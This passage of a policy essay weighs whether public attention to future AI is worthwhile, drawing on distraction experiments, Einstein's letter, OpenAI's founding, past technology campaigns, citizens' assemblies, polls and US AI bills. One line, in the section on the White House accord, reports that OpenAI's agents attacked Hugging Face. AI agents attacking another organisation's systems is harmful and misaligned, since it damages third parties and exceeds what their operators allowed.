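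The claim that *AI will be transformative*, in Karnofsky's sense, has moderate support. In under two years, the programming tasks AI can complete have grown from an hour's work to more than a day's, which would be surprising if AI were going to remain an ordinary tool. But turning that ability into medicines, buildings and institutions depends on the open-ended work at which AI still fails. The probability is hard to estimate, but it seems well above the few per cent needed to justify public attention, and well short of certainty. The strongest evidence against the claim would be several more generations of models that kept improving at checkable tasks while their scores on work like Epoch's stayed the same, because that would suggest that success in programming and mathematics does not carry over to open-ended work.

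The claim that *AI will be transformative within a few years* has the weakest support, because it depends on research continuing to accelerate and the rest of society keeping up. The main evidence for it is a partly redacted assessment of one company and an unexplained fall in loss at another. Google DeepMind's steady index, the rejected papers and an American labour market that looks little changed are evidence against it. The claim is still too likely to ignore, since METR's doubling time has held up under reanalysis and some of the people with the best access to the data have shortened their forecasts. It would become less credible if the doubling time lengthens, if Anthropic's rate of progress falls back towards its old level, or if next year's agents, given the same six days, write papers that reviewers reject for the same reasons.

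## Whether attention to future AI neglects present harms or speeds development

Public attention to AI takes time and effort, and some critics say it also does damage. Some argue that talk of a future catastrophe keeps help from people whom AI is hurting now. Others, including some who fear the catastrophe themselves, argue that such talk leads companies and governments to build AI faster. If either group is right, transformative AI has to be more likely for the attention to be worthwhile.

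### The case against dwelling on extinction

In May 2023 leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same day, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most of the signatories expected runaway AI only after an unforeseeable scientific advance. They argued that AI was already doing harm and was sure to worsen inequality and help power-hungry governments. They also wrote that anyone who really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centres and hand them over to governments.

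They also asked why anybody would trust society to handle future AI if it would not do the hard work of dealing with present AI. They were willing to discuss extreme risks, as long as those risks did not dominate the conversation.

Most of this debate is about what people should worry about first. The distraction claim, however, is the causal claim that concern about extinction reduces attention to present harms. A person could rank extinction far below biased software and still find that talk of extinction takes no attention away from campaigns against bias.

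The claim that attention to future AI neglects present harms is older than ChatGPT. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017) quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who called worries about superintelligence "irresponsibly distracting", and gives the example of software that courts used to predict whether offenders would reoffend. In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. Some ethicists add that talk of extinction by AI overshadows other dangers to humanity and the question of who will share in AI's benefits.

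Companies can also benefit from the claim that attention to future AI distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that current problems with AI deserved our full attention. Meta was building more powerful models at the time, and a public that looked only at current problems would have asked fewer questions about those models.

### What people said after reading the headlines

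Nordmann complained that ethical concern was scarce but did not measure it. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

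Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's present dangers, and a third about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

People in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the answers might combine how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. In the second study they asked about likelihood and impact separately, and in the third they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the effect of the headlines about extinction.

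| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
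| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% standard, three or four of these would look true by chance even if all of them were false, so the researchers applied a stricter test.

Headlines about extinction raised people's fear of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Nearly all their ratings of present harms rose slightly or hardly moved, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The exception was a 0.42-point drop in how much people in the second study thought present harms would matter, which narrowly failed the stricter test.

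The drop did not recur in the third study. Its published figures are consistent with anything from a true fall of about 0.2 points to a true rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible, but one as large as in the second study is unlikely. People also rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and thought AI more capable of causing them.

The paper's title goes further than its results. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

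The experiments also could not detect some kinds of distraction. Participants could rate every danger higher, because raising one rating did not require lowering another. And reading five headlines in one sitting is a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

### Newsrooms, funders and parliaments

An editor with one front page, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose between present harms and future AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, accepts that the Zurich results are evidence against the claim that attention to future AI distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

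Whether concern about future AI distracts an institution from present harms can depend on whether distraction means a smaller share of its AI time or fewer days in total. For example, a parliamentary committee might spend 10 days a year on AI, 8 of them on present harms. Alarm about extinction then leads it to spend 20 days on AI, 10 of them on present harms. The share of AI time spent on present harms has dropped from 80% to 50%, but the committee now spends two more days on them. The ten extra days came from other subjects, perhaps housing or prisons, so the alarm has distracted the committee from those subjects rather than from people harmed by AI.

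In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined step by step the claim that attention to future AI neglects present harms, and found most of it unsupported. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, so their evidence deserves more weight than their conclusion. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few months after the public statement on extinction risk from AI, dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs.

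They also rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who looked for signs of displacement in Google searches and in grants to organisations that work on present harms. Searches for AI ethics and for its best-known advocates mostly held steady or grew after the risk of extinction from AI became a news story that spring. Funders did not withdraw either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

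These figures make a collapse of interest in present harms unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had made every subject connected with AI more popular, and the campaigners might have gained even more if newspapers had written less about extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so August 2023 was early to look for an effect on funding. Copyright did seem to lose attention, since searches about it tended to fall as searches about extinction rose. But "copyright" covers far more than AI, and other events could have affected both numbers.

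Narayanan, who helped write the 2023 objection, has since said publicly that he was wrong about distraction. He changed his mind well before the Zurich results came out. He thinks campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have repeatedly benefited from each other's efforts, starting with Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

Some evidence suggests that attention to future AI does lead to neglect of present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on local air pollution. That is a reasonable defence of a two-day summit but a weaker one of a permanent body. Britain's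 AI Security Institute has shifted away from ethical questions, which is very close to what the critics predicted. Ministers may have had other reasons for the change, and another part of government could take up the neglected work. Nobody has followed the budgets and staff of such bodies closely enough to say how often this happens.

Warnings about future AI evidently did not stop European lawmakers from dealing with a present harm. In May 2026, three years after the extinction statement and at a time when such warnings were common, they agreed to ban AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. They acted after worldwide outrage over fake nudes made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on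 nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The same law also delayed protection against present harms. It postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the changes as a way to make Europe more competitive, so fear of extinction does not seem to have been the reason.

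One law proves little, because fake nudes have identifiable victims and few defenders, which makes them unusually easy to legislate against. Slower harms such as biased hiring may get less attention. The ban also did not immediately end access to these tools. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU the day after it took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

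### How a warning could speed AI up

The other complaint is that attention makes AI arrive sooner. It could do so in several ways:

- Investors who hear that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that its owners will become very rich.
- Able young people who want to work on the most important problem of their time may join the companies that are building it, even if they mean to make it safer.
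- Officials who hear that AI could decide the next war may try to get it before a rival does.
- Citizens who hear that it is coming whatever they do may stop resisting it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a danger of this kind in 2011, when DeepMind was the only one of today's leading AI companies that existed. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *attention hazard* as the added risk that comes from drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data, even when people already know them. Somebody who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and cannot investigate them all, so a government that talks constantly about defending against viruses tells terrorists that viruses are worth investigating.

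Unlike criti-hype, which repeats exaggerations, an attention hazard can come from a perfectly accurate warning.

Bostrom allowed that efforts to think about existential risk, his own field, might do more harm than good, although he believed that on balance they would reduce the danger. He did not recommend silence, because clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often make it more attractive. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, the rather dull memoirs of a British intelligence officer, the book became a bestseller.

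AI fits his account imperfectly. Its builders mostly want to do good or make money, so a warning helps them differently from how it helps the terrorist, by persuading them that the technology is possible and worth having. This effect should be strongest while few people believe that. In 2010, an argument that AI would be enormously powerful might have changed what a rich person interested in technology chose to fund. It should have less effect on investors in 2026, who already know about AI.

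Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion. They think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and that fast progress then made more people worry about extinction. That is probably right about 2023, but it doesn't settle what effect earlier warnings had, including whether ChatGPT would have existed without them.

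### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled fascism in Europe. Chemists in Berlin had recently split the uranium atom, and Einstein warned that this might make "extremely powerful bombs" conceivable. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history by Gosling (2010), Einstein believed that Germany was supporting such research and urged the American government to do the same. Roosevelt agreed in October to set up a committee on uranium. Gosling calls this the first of many decisions that led to the atomic bomb.

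People often cite Einstein's letter to Roosevelt as a warning that created the danger it described. The historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that it mattered that much. Roosevelt had already heard about the possibility of splitting atoms. His committee approved $6,000 for materials at its first meeting, and by early 1941 it had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to come soon. Wellerstein thinks that if the effort had gone no further, the United States would probably not have had a bomb ready by the summer of 1945.

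The decisive push came from Britain, where the MAUD Committee found that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought. The committee sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure the Americans understood this. Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime science, then took the work away from the uranium committee and sped it up. Wellerstein thinks the bomb might well have arrived at about the same time without Einstein's letter.

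*Dawn of a Thousand Sun* argues the opposite, describing the letter as the start of a slow "chain reaction" without which there might have been no bomb by mid-1945. Wellerstein's account is more convincing because it explains why the American work stalled and what restarted it. He also explains that the letter became so famous because the government slipped it into many early copies of its official report on the bomb after the war. The government did this because few people would argue with a well-known pacifist who had thought the work necessary.

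Even so, his account does not show that warnings in general are harmless. The MAUD Committee began with a memorandum by two more refugees who feared a German bomb, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In March 1940 they calculated that a small sphere of pure uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. If nobody had sent Einstein's letter, another alarmed physicist would still have reached a government. The news that the bomb was feasible seems to have moved officials most, and the first letter could not give them that.

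Silence might not have delayed the bomb for long either. In a discussion under his essay, Wellerstein quotes the American physicist Ernest Lawrence, who thought that if the Germans had kept their discovery secret, Americans would have made the same discovery within weeks.

The letter also differed from a call for public attention, because Einstein and Szilard wrote privately to one powerful man and recommended that America support the research. Their story is more instructive about fear of a rival. Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Nuclear Museum quotes Einstein as later saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. Szilard petitioned in 1945 against using the bomb on Japan, but President Truman did not see the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

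### OpenAI and Anthropic

The founding of OpenAI is the clearest case of warnings about AI leading people to build it. In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They helped found OpenAI that December.

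In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who was on the other side of the debate, had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed annoying a critic, and "more than anyone else" is hard to believe because Yudkowsky did not build the systems, but Altman was in a position to know why he started OpenAI.

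Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021, also saw the danger of AI as a reason to build it, and their company became OpenAI's rival. Unlike the letter to Roosevelt, these warnings reached people who then built the technology themselves.

It is much less clear how much sooner AI arrived as a result. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Powerful chatbots would very probably have come without OpenAI. They might have reached the public later, because Google had its own chatbot in 2022 but was reluctant to release it widely. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google hurried out a competitor. This suggests OpenAI brought the commercial race forward, though nobody can say by how many months or years.

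It also complicates Swoboda and colleagues' argument that ChatGPT, not talk of extinction, attracted the investment of 2023. If fear of extinction helped create OpenAI, it also contributed to ChatGPT and the investment that followed. They would need to trace the causes back before 2022 to rule this out.

Still, more public attention today will probably speed up AI much less than the early warnings did. The warnings that mattered in 2014 reached a few people with the money and skill to start a laboratory, at a time when most of their peers thought the idea absurd. A campaign to inform the public in 2026 would reach people such as nurses and town councillors, who are not going to start one.

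The main exception is governments, which can still add a lot of money and urgency. Karnofsky's worry about national security officials applies here, and Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules is a milder example. Arba Kokalari, one of the two politicians who steered the law through the European Parliament, said it would help Europe to "become an AI continent", according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. She clearly thinks AI is important, and she saw that as a reason to remove obstacles.

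### Why acceleration is the greater problem for neutrality

Both complaints describe drawbacks of attention to future AI, but they affect the independence claim differently. Neglect of present harms is a loss whichever verdict on development is right. A woman whose classmates have made fake nude pictures of her needs help whether or not anyone should build superintelligence. If attention to future AI takes away some of that help, everyone has the same reason to object, whether they support or oppose development.

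Whether an earlier arrival of advanced AI is good depends on whether people should build it quickly or not at all. In the earlier worked example, attention led to better judgement, which was worth 20 units under either verdict. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attention also brings AI forward, and that each year of this adds 8 units if fast building is right, because cures come sooner, but subtracts 8 if stopping is right, because there is less time to stop.

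| Years by which attention brings AI forward | Value if fast building is right | Value if stopping is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 28 | 12 |
| 3 | 44 | −4 |

If attention speeds up AI development by one year, it is still worthwhile under both verdicts, but it is no longer neutral, because it helps one side more than the other. If the speed-up is more than two and a half years, people who want AI stopped would do better not to draw attention to AI. The independence claim can therefore hold despite some acceleration, provided that better judgement is worth more than the lost time.

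Faster development benefits only people who want AI as soon as possible, and not all supporters of AI do. Amodei wants to build it but thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, so he too should see acceleration as a drawback. On this point, a developer who wants to pace development has more in common with Yudkowsky than with an investor who wants no limits.

If people who want AI slowed or stopped keep quiet, companies will go on describing their products to investors and ministers, and officials will hear mainly from those who want to build. It may make more sense for worried people to choose their audience and message. The British news that an atomic bomb was feasible did more to speed up the American programme than Einstein's more tentative warning, so announcements of new AI capabilities may be more likely to speed development than discussion of how to control AI.

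The table leaves out the possibility that attention also leads to restraint. A person who wants AI stopped could accept a year of acceleration if the same attention made a five-year halt much more likely.

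## Whether public attention can change the course of a technology

Attention is worth its drawbacks only if it changes what companies and governments do. In the earlier formula, *q* is the amount by which attention raises society's chance of choosing well. If *q* is zero, the argument for attention fails, however much AI matters. Nobody can measure *q* for AI in advance, but people have tried to influence powerful technologies before, and some organised attempts to influence AI are now old enough to judge.

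### Gene splicing, GM crops and the bomb

In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. Researchers had paused some of these experiments the year before because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The participants agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments and resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the next few years, when the feared harm did not appear.

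Journalists attended the Asilomar meeting, but the public had no part in the decision, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The meeting is good evidence that a small profession can restrain itself for a while, but it provides very little evidence about whether public attention can change the course of a technology.

In 1976, Harvard was planning a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier recombinant DNA experiments. That summer the city council asked for a halt of several months and appointed a board of local residents, including a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil company, to study the question. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond the federal rules, and the city made the recommendations law. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology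 industry.

Britain's "GM Nation?" debate, held in June and July 2003, drew people to more than 600 meetings and produced about 37,000 feedback forms, most of them hostile to genetically modified (GM) crops. Many of those who came had already made up their minds, so the organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been involved in the issue and had them meet twice in small groups. They grew more worried as they learned more, but also accepted more of the possible benefits. The debate had little visible effect on the government's decisions the following March. The government rejected a general ban and approved one type of maize, with conditions. It opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, but mainly because field trials had found that growing them harmed wildlife.

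Yet British farmers never grew the maize. Its maker, Bayer, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic, and nobody grew GM crops commercially in Britain for the next twenty years. Public attention had limited the technology mainly through the shops, years before the official debate. Under pressure from customers, supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands in 1998 and 1999, which made GM crops a poor investment. A few chains sold most of Britain's food, and each could change its suppliers without waiting for a law.

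Public pressure also helped restrict nuclear testing. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll fell on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year. Tens of millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In St Louis, scientists collected baby teeth from local families and showed that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was building up in children. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union started again in 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

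Public pressure helped bring about the treaty, but so did the Cuban missile crisis, which had badly frightened both superpowers ten months earlier. The treaty left out underground tests because telling a small one from an earthquake might have required on-site inspections, and the governments could not agree on how many to allow. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to carry out most of their tests underground, while France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Fallout still dropped sharply, so the people who had campaigned against it largely got what they wanted, but the treaty did not end the arms race as others had hoped.

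### Why some of these efforts worked

Starting early mattered less than the Collingridge dilemma would suggest. Atmospheric nuclear testing and GM food both already existed, but it helped that ordinary life did not yet rely on them. Governments had been testing nuclear bombs for 18 years when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, but almost nobody outside the armed forces and the weapons laboratories depended on atmospheric tests, so ending them had little effect on anyone else. British shoppers turned against GM food while they could still easily buy something else.

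If these cases are a guide, the public has a better chance of influencing whether companies build superintelligence than of removing chatbots from daily life. Some offices, schools and hospitals are coming to depend on current AI, but nobody depends on superintelligence, because it does not exist.

The successful campaigns also pressured those who could act. Three governments had carried out nearly all the nuclear tests, and a few supermarket chains could close a market to GM food. The official GM debate, by contrast, reported to ministers who had never promised to follow its findings. Few companies can build the most advanced AI, just as few governments tested nuclear weapons, but these companies can copy one another quickly and their governments want them to win.

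### Asking the public about AI

The clearest case of a public exercise that led to a law about AI comes from Taiwan. In 2024 its digital ministry held an online assembly about fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to fake the faces of well-known people. The assembly had 450 citizens, chosen to match the population, according to the ministry's *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*. The cabinet sent draft anti-fraud laws to parliament that May, and parliament passed them in July. Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalls that more than 85% of the participants were happy with the package and that the rest could accept it. Tang also says that advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect.

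A minister who organised an assembly may be biased in judging its success, and other things may have contributed to the fall. Taipei Times (2024) reported a high level of consensus on fraud and little parliamentary debate over the laws, so legislators might have acted without the assembly. Fraud was also an easy subject, because hardly anyone defends it and a few large platforms carry most of the advertisements. The assembly did shape a law, but the law restricted one use of AI and did not restrict its development.

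More recent exercises have had less effect. In November 2025 a university institute in Lausanne ran an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the organisers wrote to 7,000 people chosen at random. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend, and a weighted draw picked 40 who roughly matched the population. They spent two weekends hearing experts, choosing issues and voting on the wording of 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a label for work made by people, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

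The organisers promise only that the results will "inform" academic and political debate, and no authority has to respond. The assembly was also not fully independent of its subject. The institute's own professor gave the main introduction to AI, and the participants asked for long-term research funding for institutions including EPFL, the university that houses the institute. They still rated the organisers' neutrality very highly.

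On average, the Swiss participants viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. In "GM Nation?", people became more worried as they learned more. Neither exercise had a control group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the people who supplied it. Still, the contrast is evidence against the idea that careful attention always moves public opinion in the same direction.

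A *deliberative poll* can test this better. Participants receive balanced briefing material, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. Researchers then compare their opinions with those of a similar group that did none of this. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 on Colorado's AI law, with 202 people from across the country, 52 from Colorado, and control groups for both.

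The same laboratory ran an industry forum a month later, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* calls the first of its kind. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part, and 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. These people were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and became open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as a rule that the agent must ask before completing an action. The companies praised the exercise, but the laboratory's account mentions no product that any of them changed as a result. Anthropic had earlier asked about 1,000 people to help draft principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*. A company that consults the public this way still decides which answers to use.

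The largest of these exercises was in Canada, where the public had the month of October 2025 to comment on the government's next AI strategy. *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, published by the industry ministry (ISED), reports more than 11,000 participants, 35% of them from technology and cybersecurity and 10% from health care. The ministry used AI models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify common themes in 64,600 answers. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist accused the ministry of creating a false consensus. A keyword count in BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* found that the public was divided, and the minister's office did not explain how it had weighted the responses. Scassa adds in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that such a short deadline favours people with time and resources.

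Canada released its AI strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. *'No one asked for this'* (Docto, 2026) reports that the strategy was meant to help Canada catch up with other countries in using AI, and that many Canadians complained about it online. Prime Minister Mark Carney introduced it with the words "AI is here", which left little room for people who had asked for less of it. The minister responsible had promised to deal with copyright, but the word does not appear in the strategy's 50 pages, according to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*. In July the government opened another consultation, ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), which asks about labelling AI-generated content, recording serious incidents and tracking AI agents. The public may have more influence on these narrower questions, but the government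 had already settled the general direction.

Other countries are still discussing whether to hold an assembly. An assembly was among the 85 recommendations in an Irish parliamentary committee's first report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The committee had to ask again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That month, a report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* urged the British government to set up a permanent assembly.

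### Worry, knowledge and influence

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

The wording of a question can change such results, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that selected participants randomly. All five found more negative than positive views. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Roser also cites a September poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival".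 That question is a weak test of what people expect, because a person can be somewhat concerned about something they consider very unlikely.

These polls reveal little about what people know. Gallup found that familiarity with AI and negative views of it have risen together. Among adults under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. But respondents rate their own familiarity, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know how it works or who regulates it. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said AI was advancing too quickly even though they could answer "not sure", as 16% did.

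Influence is even harder to measure, because a researcher has to compare what the public wanted with what officials later did and then rule out other causes. People who are worried about AI may not even try to influence policy. A British petition, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament. One obscure petition proves little, but it illustrates why a majority in a poll shouldn't be treated as a movement.

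### The midterms, Congress and the White House

Two months before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Democratic strategists were complaining that their party had not turned the public's anger into a programme. Their evidence, reported in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026), included a poll in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage AI, social media and the big technology companies. Data centres were the one partial exception. The strategists had an interest in telling their party that fighting the industry would win votes, but Labow's figures also suggest that neither party had a clear advantage on AI: 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

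AI became a campaign issue. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes candidates from both parties who campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to the newsletter Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). The industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favoured AI safety did well. Politicians therefore have less reason to fear the industry's money, which may matter more than the votes that AI changed.

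By early December members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of them law. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in other respects:

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
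|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended harm, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

The public complains most consistently about the speed of AI development, but of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would give the government direct power over it. The act is still a draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three goes as far as the permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar want. Any of them would also need President Trump's signature. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026)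 reports that he has resisted slowing AI down for fear of helping China.

The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI). Six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, are to have safety teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord does not slow any company down, and it is not legally binding.

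Public worry cannot explain the timing of the accord by itself, because about as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in February as in September. Between those months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei then called for a slower pace, less than three weeks before the accord, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Steady public concern may have made politicians more ready to respond to these events, much as years of protest before the missile crisis had prepared governments for a test ban. But nobody has shown that the accord would have been weaker without that concern.

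### Whether the public knows enough

Most citizens and many elected politicians cannot judge a safety test for an advanced model, but voters can set aims without choosing the technical means. People who campaigned against nuclear fallout did not have to design a system for detecting explosions, and the residents of Cambridge could decide how much extra risk their city should accept without telling biologists how to splice genes. In Colorado, where legislators have been rewriting the state's AI law, State Senator Robert Rodriguez said that consumers should be able to find out about a decision and have a chance to correct it (Birkeland, 2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations*), an aim that voters can support or oppose without understanding the software.

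Popular aims are often too vague to settle what should be done. Amodei, Yudkowsky and eight in ten Americans all want people to stay in control of AI, but they disagree about whether to build it. Officials can also meet a demand literally without serving its purpose, as when governments moved their bomb tests underground. The public therefore has to stay involved long enough to say what it would give up, such as faster medical progress in return for a longer period of testing. Polls are poorly suited to this because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, they give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. A citizens’ assembly can ask about such trade-offs directly, but it involves very few people.

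### Whether the issue will become partisan

Majorities in both American parties are uneasy about AI, but the gap between them may be growing. Nearly four months before the AP-NORC poll, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI and found a much smaller gap.

| Poll, 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, late May to 1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
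| Pew, June | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 points |
| AP-NORC, late September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

Different pollsters use different methods, so the last row may exaggerate the change. An election campaign in which a Republican president opposed a slowdown could also have changed some Republicans' views. If the gap is real, it would make legislation harder to pass while the parties share power and easier to repeal when power changes hands.

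Public attention to AI has not divided people neatly by party so far. The administration wants Congress to override state AI laws, but two attempts had failed by the spring of 2026, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), written for the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop one of them.

### Whether alarm produces bad laws

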